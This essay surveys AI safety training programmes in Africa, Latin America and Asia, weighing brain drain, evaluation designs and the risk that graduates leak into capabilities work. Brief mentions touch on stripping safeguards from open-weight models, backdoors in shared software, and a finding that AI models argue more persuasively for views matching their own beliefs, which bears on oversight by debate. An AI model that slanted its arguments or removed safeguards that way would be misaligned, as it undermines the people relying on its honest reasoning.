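Condor Camp has since closed, as has the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students* (2024) records a single grant of $652,465, which is most of what Coefficient Giving is thought to have spent on safety training in Latin America. The camps' alumni may still be working in the field, so the closure doesn't show that the camps failed, but no organiser is now responsible for finding out where those alumni went.

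### ILINA and the Cape Town fellowship

ILINA has run a seminar and fellowship in Kenya since 2022. ILINA Program (2024) describes a 12-week seminar for undergraduates, held in Nairobi or online, on global catastrophic risks and animal welfare. Recent graduates could take the seminar and then spend three months on a mentored project, with a stipend of $3,500. The 2026 fellowship pays more and focuses on AI.

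Alumni of ILINA's first two rounds went on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme in animal advocacy. The animal advocacy placement is a reasonable result for ILINA but shouldn't count as one for AI safety. In a later funding appeal, ILINA Program claims a record of helping Africans join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers.

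The written work is easier to check. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, co-wrote the 2024 paper on why Global South governments should care about highly capable AI and the proposal for an African task force. These papers are good evidence that ILINA's leadership contributes to the debate, but weak evidence about a typical fellow, who may have written one unpublished report and then gone to law school.

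The fellowship in Cape Town could afford six fellows when it appealed for donations, and eventually found money for ten. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, and the foundation paid for much of it and oversaw the research.

The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Only two of those eight countries are in Africa, so the programme may have done more to develop Cape Town as a place to do research than to increase the number of African researchers, though both were among its aims.

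Their projects dealt with what happens when many AI agents act for different people. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Abead designed a benchmark that tests whether an agent can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu studied how similarity between agents might lead them to cooperate.

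These are fairly ambitious topics for three months. More than 80 people came to the closing presentations in April 2026, but it is much too soon to know whether the fellows will stay in the field. One early sign of success is that PIBBSS (2026), the organisation whose fellowship model Cape Town copied, chose the city for its first winter fellowship, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027.

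AI Safety South Africa has also run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Its director, Leo Hyams, reports having supported at least ten people in major career moves into AI safety, including an engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. If all ten came through the courses, that is about one participant in twenty.

### Papers without a laboratory in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, or BAISH, began in 2024 and has taught more than 80 people. BAISH says one of its courses lasts 13 weeks, with a meeting every Friday afternoon and two to three hours of reading. Participants get a certificate if they attend seven of nine sessions and finish a project. They need good English, which excludes some able students in a Spanish-speaking city.

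The next step is a six-month research scholarship called AISAR. Scholars work 20 hours a week with a mentor and receive a computing budget and $600 a month. This comes to about $7 an hour, half the hourly rate of ILINA's $5,000 scholarship. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a grant of $77,000 for the programme, which matches students with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. Six people took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round will have 15.

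BAISH lists seven pieces of work from June to November 2025: three research papers (one for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference), three hackathon projects and a master's thesis. One of the papers found that AI models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This matters for supervision by debate, which works better if honest arguments have an advantage. The team that won first place at one hackathon found four ways round a proposed moratorium on superintelligence and suggested ten amendments.

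This is impressive for a volunteer group with no laboratory, but it depends on very few people. The hub marks only three of the authors as its own, and its co-founders, Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo, account for six of the seven pieces between them. If those two took jobs elsewhere, the list might stop growing. FAIR, a related organisation at the university, works on alignment and the evaluation of AI systems. If it gets long-term posts, it could become the laboratory the region lacks.

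BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* reports that the hub helped at least five members, including its directors, into full-time AI safety roles and 20 into outside programmes. Eight of those 20 places were at ML4Good, whose bootcamps are introductory, so the hub's placements range from short courses to full-time jobs. Sixteen volunteers run the hub, and in 2026 its directors were paying some part-time staff out of their own money.

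### Targets set in advance in Manila

WhiteBox Research, founded in the Philippines in 2023, trains people in mechanistic interpretability. Its first fellowship ran from February to August 2024 and took 10 to 15 hours a week, mostly on Saturdays. Fifty-three people applied and 13 got in. Their average age was 21.

Its co-founder Brian Tan described the selection in updates on Manifund. Applicants solved visual puzzles and wrote about two essays on AI alignment, then attempted programming problems that GPT-4 found difficult, and finally had an unstructured interview. The organisers looked for ability more than experience, and one person they chose had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

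After training, ten of the 13 did three months of guided research. Four fellows had already won third place in a hackathon with a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous questions. Another fellow was on a team that won a different hackathon, but the team included a WhiteBox staff member, so the win is weaker evidence of the training's effect.

WhiteBox Research (2024) also published its goals in advance, with probabilities. It put the chance that its fellows would solve or make real progress on at least four open research problems by the end of September 2024 at 54%. "Real progress" meant work that equalled a specific existing piece of research. It put the chance that at least one fellow would win a research place or job of at least half-time by the end of the year at 75%, counting only places the fellow would not have won without the programme.

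Few training programmes set targets beforehand, and more should, because an organiser who has named a target can't quietly replace it with whatever went well. These targets were low, though. One fellow in 13 is 8%, so a programme could meet that target by admitting one exceptional person, even if it taught its fellows nothing.

WhiteBox won $93,200 for a second round in September 2024 and later reported progress on it. Elsewhere in the region, the first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship was due to finish on 4 December 2026, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* (2026).

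### Whether the graduates leave

Many organisers worry that the people they train will leave to work elsewhere. A student might, for example, finish ILINA's fellowship, publish a paper and get an offer from London. Agbeyangi and Lukose list the emigration of skilled people among the continuing weaknesses of African AI.

Figures for India cover AI researchers in general. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, grouped researchers with papers at NeurIPS by the country of their first degree. Nearly all the Indian graduates in its 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 about a fifth were working in India. NeurIPS is one of the hardest conferences to get into, so these researchers probably emigrate more than most, and few of them work on safety. African and Latin American countries are not among the leading countries of origin in the tracker.

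The regional programmes offer only fragmentary evidence. The employers that BAISH names for its members (Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research) are all foreign, although people can work for them remotely from Buenos Aires. Condor Camp's best placement was at GovAI in Britain. Most of the organised safety training in Latin America seems to send people to organisations outside the region. By contrast, Gathoni Ireri went from a Nairobi university to research posts at ILINA and the University of Cape Town.

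#### The case that departure empties a region

In the earlier example, a city with two mentors had four after six years because one student in four stayed to teach. If every student leaves, the city still has two mentors, or one if a mentor leaves as well.

Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011) studied a similar problem with Indian patents in *Brain Drain or Brain Bank?*. They used citations between patents to estimate how much knowledge from people nearby and from Indians who had moved abroad helped inventors in India. On average, emigration reduced the knowledge available to these inventors, because they lost more when a nearby colleague left than they gained from having a contact abroad. But contacts abroad were especially valuable for India's most important inventions.

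AI safety may differ, since researchers share most of their work online within days, but much of what a mentor teaches never gets written down.

#### The case that emigrants give back

Emigration can also increase the number of people who train. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, found that when the United States admitted more foreign nurses, many more Filipinos enrolled in nursing courses. For every nurse who emigrated, the Philippines licensed about nine additional nurses.

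In general, if a share d of the people trained will leave, a country ends up with more of them at home only if the prospect of leaving multiplies the number trained by more than

1 / (1 − d)

If half of graduates leave, the number trained has to more than double to increase the number who stay. Philippine nursing schools managed this because they could charge fees and open new courses. Safety fellowships can't easily do the same. The Cape Town programme had over 1,000 applicants for ten places, and another thousand hoping for jobs in London would not have increased the number of places. The nursing result is therefore encouraging for large, cheap courses but is weak evidence about small fellowships.

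Requiring graduates to return has a drawback too. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) compared foreign scientists with American doctorates whose visas required them to leave the United States with similar scientists who could stay. Those from poorer countries who had to leave produced less research than those who could stay, while those from rich countries did about as well. The study counted the scientists' own research but not the students they taught at home, and teaching might be most of what a returning safety researcher contributes.

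Some people who go abroad also help build research capacity at home. LawAI's *Cecil Abungu* describes a law degree in Nairobi, followed by a master's at Harvard and a PhD at Cambridge. Abungu has also coordinated ILINA during at least part of that time abroad. The foreign training and contacts may have helped ILINA get its fellows into programmes overseas. This is only one example, and programme websites don't list emigrants who never helped anyone at home.

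How much a country loses when a graduate leaves seems to depend mostly on whether there was a job for them at home. If the University of Cape Town had a permanent post for a graduate who left and could find nobody else to fill it, the loss would be real. A programme could reduce such losses by offering graduates abroad a paid term of teaching at home each year, a much smaller commitment than returning permanently.

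### How to find out what a programme adds

Most programmes measure participants' satisfaction or intentions. After a weekend hackathon in Bogotá in 2026, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey said they were now trying to move into AI safety. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, advises treating this result with caution. It is easy to feel committed to a new career at the end of a weekend event, and people who were bored are less likely to respond.

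Some organisers try to estimate how much difference their programme made. TARA, a 14-week Saturday course in Sydney and Melbourne, asked its 19 graduates how likely they would have been to complete the same material alone. Their average answer was 42%, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. TARA could have tested this estimate with little effort by asking the 25 applicants it didn't select how much of the material they had covered a year later.

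Outside evaluators can help, but in a small field they usually have ties to the people they assess. When the consultancy Arb assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into research teams, it used a survey and tracked what participants did afterwards. Arb disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp, and it sensibly had another colleague carry out the investigation.

The most useful evidence would be a comparison like the one MATS could make with its waiting list. Three years later, an evaluator would contact applicants who narrowly got in and applicants who narrowly missed, and record for each person:

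- whether they spend at least half their working time on AI safety
- which country they live in, and which country their employer is in
- whether they supervise or teach anyone, and where those students are

The country where graduates work matters because a programme can add researchers to the field without adding any to its region. Suppose there are 40 applicants on each side of the acceptance cutoff. Of those accepted, 12 now do safety work abroad and 8 do it at home. If the rejected group has 2 abroad and 8 at home, the programme has added ten researchers to the field without reducing the number in the region. If the rejected group has 2 abroad and 14 at home, the programme has taken six researchers away from the region, though its list of successful alumni would be the same.

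No single programme here is big enough for a reliable comparison between accepted fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose that six of ten fellows were still in the field after three years, compared with three of ten who narrowly missed. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 40 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 30% and 20% would take nearly 300 in each.

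Programmes could pool their results. The South African Condor Camp, the Cape Town fellowship, the first AISAR round and the first WhiteBox round accepted 53 people in total. If they had kept their ranked lists of applicants, they could detect a large average effect, though they couldn't tell which programme had caused it. Pooling would also protect privacy, since anyone could identify the only Sudanese fellow in a table of ten.

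Narrowly rejected applicants often find another programme, which reduces the difference in outcomes between them and those admitted. The comparison is still useful to a funder, who wants to know what a place in Cape Town adds to what the person would have done otherwise. For some applicants, that would have been MATS.

A lottery would be better still. With 1,000 applicants, the organisers in Cape Town could choose five fellows outright, then draw lots for the other five places among the next 15 candidates, whom they think equally good. Nobody would lose a place to a clearly weaker candidate, and the winners and losers of the draw would differ only by chance. Repeating the lottery over several rounds would build up a larger sample.

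WhiteBox's first fellows will be three years past the end of their programme in August 2027, the South African campers in November 2027 and the Cape Town fellows in April 2029. ILINA's 2022 and 2023 fellows have already reached that point, and a few weeks of sending emails and searching public profiles would show how many of them still work on AI safety, and how many do so in Africa.

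## Whether training safety researchers is low-risk

Tracing ILINA's early fellows would also show whether any of them now work on making AI more powerful. A student who learns to find a model's flaws learns much of what an AI company needs to build the next one, so a training programme can have a harmful effect as well as no effect.

Some people who run or fund this training think the danger is small. An organiser of Condor Camp in Brazil put this most clearly in 2023, advising newcomers in low- and middle-income countries to start with modest teaching projects and writing that these typically have "low downside risks", especially without heavy advertising. The organiser was not judging every programme, and had recently written a memo arguing that the field should slow its expansion around the world.

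Bergal of Coefficient Giving instead claims that most efforts by "thoughtful, high-context individuals" to bring people into the field will be "very positive in expectation". This claim is about the average result, so a particular effort could still go badly wrong, and Bergal accepts that this work can do harm.

Training safety researchers might be low-risk because trained people can change direction as knowledge changes, programmes are cheap and easy to stop, teaching reveals few secrets, and most governments accept such training.

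### Changing direction and stopping

Ryan Kidd of MATS compared the programme to an index fund, which buys a little of everything because nobody knows which shares will do best. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said about 27% of the current programme was on testing models, 26% on studying how they work inside and 18% on supervising and controlling them. The rest covered agency, governance and security. If one of these subjects turns out to be a dead end, the people working on it can move to another.

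Training researchers in many subjects protects against choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't help if safety research itself speeds up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have done so. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and Kidd thinks it helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT. Kidd is "50-50" on whether it advanced AI unnecessarily, but thinks somebody else would soon have developed it otherwise.

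People who can change direction can also leave safety altogether. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 30 said the programme had strengthened their CV and 24 mentioned professional contacts, both of which are useful for getting almost any job in AI.

Training programmes are cheap compared with data centres. An early online course on AI alignment, run from Cambridge, cost £440 per student. A funder who sees a problem can refuse to pay for another round, but closing a programme doesn't change where its graduates work. If ten of them have joined teams that build frontier models, they will probably stay there.

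Stopping a training programme can also do harm, because programmes are harder to restart than to stop. After FTX failed, several training projects in poorer countries slowed down or froze. When funding resumed months later, some organisers had already left, partly because their families needed a steady income.

### What teaching reveals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined a harder case than a course in Nairobi: joint research between rivals such as the United States and China. They identify four risks. The work could:

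- advance the most capable AI systems everywhere
- help a rival to catch up
- expose sensitive information about other strategic technology
- give somebody an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

The size of these risks depends on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate fairly easily on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because they would mostly be writing down what both sides already know. They say much the same about methods for verifying claims about AI systems, such as a developer's claim about how much compute it used to train a model.

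Methods for testing models for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, researchers may need detailed knowledge of their own country's networks. A precise test of whether a model can help make a weapon could also guide someone trying to build such a model. Even the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance can be sensitive. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their products.

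Bucknall and colleagues didn't assess general training, but their reasoning suggests that it reveals little sensitive information. A course that teaches published papers and uses open-weight models passes on what anyone can already read or download. They give a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

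The risk grows as students move from courses to research. The Cape Town fellowship brought together people from rival countries, but their work on cooperation between AI agents was unlikely to expose a state secret. A project on biological weapons could expose one, and so could a placement that gave a fellow access to an unreleased model. Organisers can mostly avoid this by choosing other subjects, such as models' false or biased answers. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation could be especially useful for testing models in many languages, and researchers in Africa and India have an advantage in that work.

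Providing shared computers requires more caution than giving lectures. A university cluster is far too small to train a frontier model, but a user could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with little compute.

Secrecy is therefore a good reason to consider ordinary courses low-risk. But it addresses only part of the worry, because a student can help advance AI using skills that were never secret.

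### Whether governments accept it

There is little evidence that most governments accept such training. Britain and Canada fund the hub in Cape Town, and India hosted the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch. These three governments already favour the work, so their support is weak evidence about the other 190 or so.

A government may also welcome safety training as a way to get more AI engineers, which makes the training riskier. Many poorer countries mainly want to keep up with AI, and their politicians can see safety as a luxury for countries that are already rich. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have talked about protecting the Amazon in this way. A ministry that pays for a safety course to get more engineers may be pleased when the graduates go to work on making models more powerful.

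### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage into capabilities work is the most obvious way for a programme to do harm. Suppose that s graduates enter safety and each does an amount of good b, while c graduates enter capabilities work and each does an amount of harm d. The programme does more good than harm when

s × b > c × d

Dividing both sides by c × b gives

s / c > d / b

If eight graduates go into safety work for each one who goes into capabilities, the programme helps as long as a capabilities researcher does less than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

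A member of the MATS team gave the 8:1 ratio in a comment on Bergal's 2026 essay. The comment refers to the programme's long-term career data, but doesn't give the number of alumni, the date of the data or the definition of a capabilities job.

Other figures are more favourable. Richards reports a survey from early to mid-2024 in which 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 56 (78%) were doing safety research, either in a job or independently, and one (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

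MATS lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, but two of them answered too late for the statistics, so the ratio depends on one person and is very fragile. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first stage of training a model. Another described work on startups meant to improve AI safety, so alumni don't all mean the same thing by "capabilities".

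People who left the field may also be less likely to answer. About 85 alumni didn't reply. If half of them worked in safety and a tenth in capabilities, the ratio for all alumni would be about 10:1, close to the figure in the comment.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, which avoided the problem of unanswered surveys. Around 80% appeared to be working in AI safety. About 4.5% were at frontier AI companies but not on explicit safety teams. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, with some help from AI tools, and calls the 80% a rough indication. People who have left the field may not mention a safety fellowship on their profile.

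| Source | People covered | Working in safety | Possible leakage | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richards | 72 MATS alumni | 78% | 1.4% in capabilities work | 56:1 |
| Clay | 647 people from nine fellowships | about 80% | about 4.5% at frontier companies, outside safety teams | about 18:1 |
| Comment by MATS team member | not stated | not stated | not stated | 8:1 |

#### Safety jobs at AI companies

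All of these ratios depend on whether a safety job at a company that builds frontier models counts as safety work. MATS counts these jobs as safety work. In a call for applications, it says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and the first employers it names are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 8:1 ratio is probably based on the same definition.

If 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety and the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is 8:1, then ten work on capabilities. Suppose 20 of the 80 have safety jobs at AI companies. Someone who thinks those jobs mainly help the companies release stronger models could count them as capabilities work, leaving 60 people in safety and 30 in capabilities, or 2:1. The programme would then help only if a capabilities researcher did less than twice as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

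#### How much harm one person does

The exact ratio of trainees who enter safety to those who enter capabilities matters less than d/b, the harm from one added capabilities researcher divided by the benefit from one added safety researcher. Nobody has measured d/b. In 2023 MATS estimated that adding one typical safety scholar would offset the harm from adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, which puts d/b between 0.1 and 0.2. It argued that most capabilities researchers do work that hardly matters, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. If eight trainees enter safety for every one who enters capabilities, the harm would cancel only about 1% to 3% of the benefit.

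The person who gave the 8:1 ratio now thinks one safety researcher balances closer to 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy". It would be unwise to rely on any of these informed guesses when they change by a factor of ten or more without new measurements.

These estimates also compare typical researchers, and graduates of a highly selective fellowship are not typical. Somebody good enough for a leading company's pretraining team might do far more to speed up AI than the average engineer. If that person did ten times as much harm as a safety researcher did good, a programme that produced eight safety researchers for each such person would do more harm than good.

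#### What graduates would have done anyway

Counting graduates' jobs doesn't show what the programme changed. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its scholars would have gone into AI anyway, since only 10% were undergraduates and the typical scholar was doing a master's or PhD in a technical subject.

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 graduates work in safety and ten on capabilities, a ratio of 8:1. The programme's effect depends on what they would have done without it. If 40 would have worked in safety and 30 on capabilities, the programme has added 40 people to safety and taken 20 away from capabilities. But if 76 would have worked in safety and only two on capabilities, it has added four people to safety and eight to capabilities.

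#### Why a better ratio is not enough

One reader of Bergal's essay defended such programmes with an example. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from ten to one to seven to one.

The same calculation would also favour a programme that sent 900 people into capabilities work and only 100 into safety, because 10,900 capabilities researchers to 1,100 safety researchers is slightly better than ten to one. A programme improves the ratio whenever its graduates choose safety more often than the existing workforce does.

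Whether training safety researchers makes the world safer depends on what they go on to do. If some safety research takes years no matter how many people work on it, hundreds of new capabilities researchers could use up more time than the new safety researchers save. Safety is neglected, so an extra researcher there should achieve more than one in capabilities. This is a good reason to expect d/b to be low, but we can't tell from the ratio how low it is.

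### Whether the field helped create the AI companies

A few exceptional people could matter more than all the typical graduates. Another reader of Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if we count those companies, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

Anthropic's history partly supports this. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, recalled that even people very worried about AI saw one legitimate reason to found the company, which was that safety researchers need frontier models to study.

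Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly has to count the benefits broadly too. The same community worried publicly about AI for many years, and other people now turn to it for guidance. Habryka thinks this may outweigh the harm from faster progress, but also finds it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect has been strongly negative.

Bergal is more confident that the effect was good. Bergal doubts that slower progress would have given society much more useful time, and thinks people would have faced the same risks more blindly. Kidd similarly thinks that a delay of a year or two would have produced little extra safety research. The safety field was tiny before ChatGPT and grew partly because of it, and some experiments, such as having models debate each other, needed more capable models.

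Bergal funds this work and Kidd runs a programme, so both have some interest in a favourable answer. A delay might also have given governments time to write rules, even if it produced few extra papers, but there is no way to test this.

The objection is much weaker for a new course in Nairobi. As Bergal points out, AI now attracts enormous sums from people with no interest in catastrophic risk, so further training should speed it up much less than the early efforts may have done. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed mass recruitment on the grounds that this would lower the field's quality. Frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, so holding back on safety training doesn't seem to have slowed them much. A graduate who joined one of them could still make an important discovery, however.

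### Bad teaching and bad leaders

Bergal says people can also do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to a wide audience, alienating those who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to individuals who make the field worse. Bergal cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, as an example of substantial harm from the wider community.

All three could be worse in a country with very few safety groups. An official in London who hears a careless talk can easily hear a better one, but in a small country it may be the only one the official ever hears. Other organisations with different aims will also readily advise the government instead. The Condor Camp organiser therefore advised new groups to build a teaching record and get feedback from experienced people before approaching policymakers.

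Some alienation has already happened. The same organiser says that after the FTX scandal, professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. These are anecdotes, but a student who needs a professor's reference might well drop the subject after such a warning.

A badly chosen leader is especially dangerous when they alone control the local course, the contacts abroad and the fellowship recommendations, because students who disagree have nowhere else to go. MATS has had a related worry, that scholars might accept their mentors' views too readily. It asked them to write their own research plan after a month, explaining which danger they were working on and how the project would help. Several changed mentors during the programme. A student in Nairobi could write the same kind of plan but might have no other mentor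 to move to.

### Leakage where safety jobs are scarce

No published data compare leakage in Africa, Latin America or South Asia with leakage from MATS, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning alone.

Leakage could be higher because graduates have fewer safety jobs to choose from. But most of those who can't find one will probably go into ordinary software, banking or teaching, where they do little or no harm. Even AI work, such as adapting an existing model to answer questions for a Kenyan bank, often does nothing to bring more powerful frontier models closer.

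Two hypothetical programmes, one in London and one in Nairobi, each have 20 graduates. In London, 16 enter safety, two join frontier capabilities teams and two do something else. In Nairobi, four enter safety, one joins a frontier capabilities team abroad and 15 take ordinary jobs. Nairobi has sent half as many people into frontier capabilities work as London, although its ratio of safety to capabilities researchers looks worse, at 4:1 compared with 8:1. Its larger problem is that it has produced only a quarter as many safety researchers.

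Graduates who emigrate are more of a concern. The Condor Camp organiser had met people from poorer countries who accepted the arguments for AI safety, went abroad for fellowships and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. Each of them could do as much harm as a graduate from London, and some might never have got such a job without the training.

Low pay, one of the usual protections, may also fail. In 2023 MATS said that it deliberately made its programme less attractive than comparable ones in industry, partly by paying much less than its typical scholar could earn from an internship. This deters somebody who could get an internship in San Francisco, but the same stipend can look very generous in Nairobi, where it would attract people who simply want a career in AI. MATS also asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, which would probably work better as a filter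 in Nairobi than low pay.

Habryka suggests judging programmes by where they send people. The worst send graduates to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the best send them to jobs that mainly involve helping others understand what is happening. By this test, a programme that trains advisers for Kenya's regulator is safer than one that prepares people for AI companies. But the adviser programme could still waste a lot of money if the regulator has no budget to hire anyone.

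### Harm and waste

The claim that training safety researchers is low-risk can mean that a programme is unlikely to do harm (leave the world worse off than if nobody had run it) or that it is unlikely to be wasteful (achieve little for the time and money it uses). The reasons people give for the claim mostly concern harm.

A fellowship that places everyone on safety teams at frontier companies wastes few spots, but if those teams mostly help the companies move faster, it could do more harm than a course whose graduates all return to their old jobs. Such a course does almost no harm, though it may achieve nothing.

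The risk of waste is substantial. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire very selectively. Automation is raising the standard further. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. This was probably a sensible next step for some, but others may have done it because they couldn't find a job.

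A low price per student doesn't guarantee good value. If a $20,500 fellowship in Cape Town raises a fellow's chance of a lasting safety career by 20 percentage points, each additional researcher costs about $100,000, but if it raises the chance by only two points, each costs more than $1 million. Free courses also take people's time. If 1,000 students each spend 30 hours on one, that adds up to about 15 years of full-time work.

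Fellows bear some of this risk themselves. Someone who leaves a secure job in Nairobi for a three-month fellowship may have relatives who depend on that income. One of Bergal's readers proposed a kind of insurance for able people who try to start training programmes. If they failed and couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected most people to find a job within a few months. A smaller version for fellows in Nairobi, covering perhaps three months of job-hunting, would cost much less and might attract good applicants who can't currently afford the risk.
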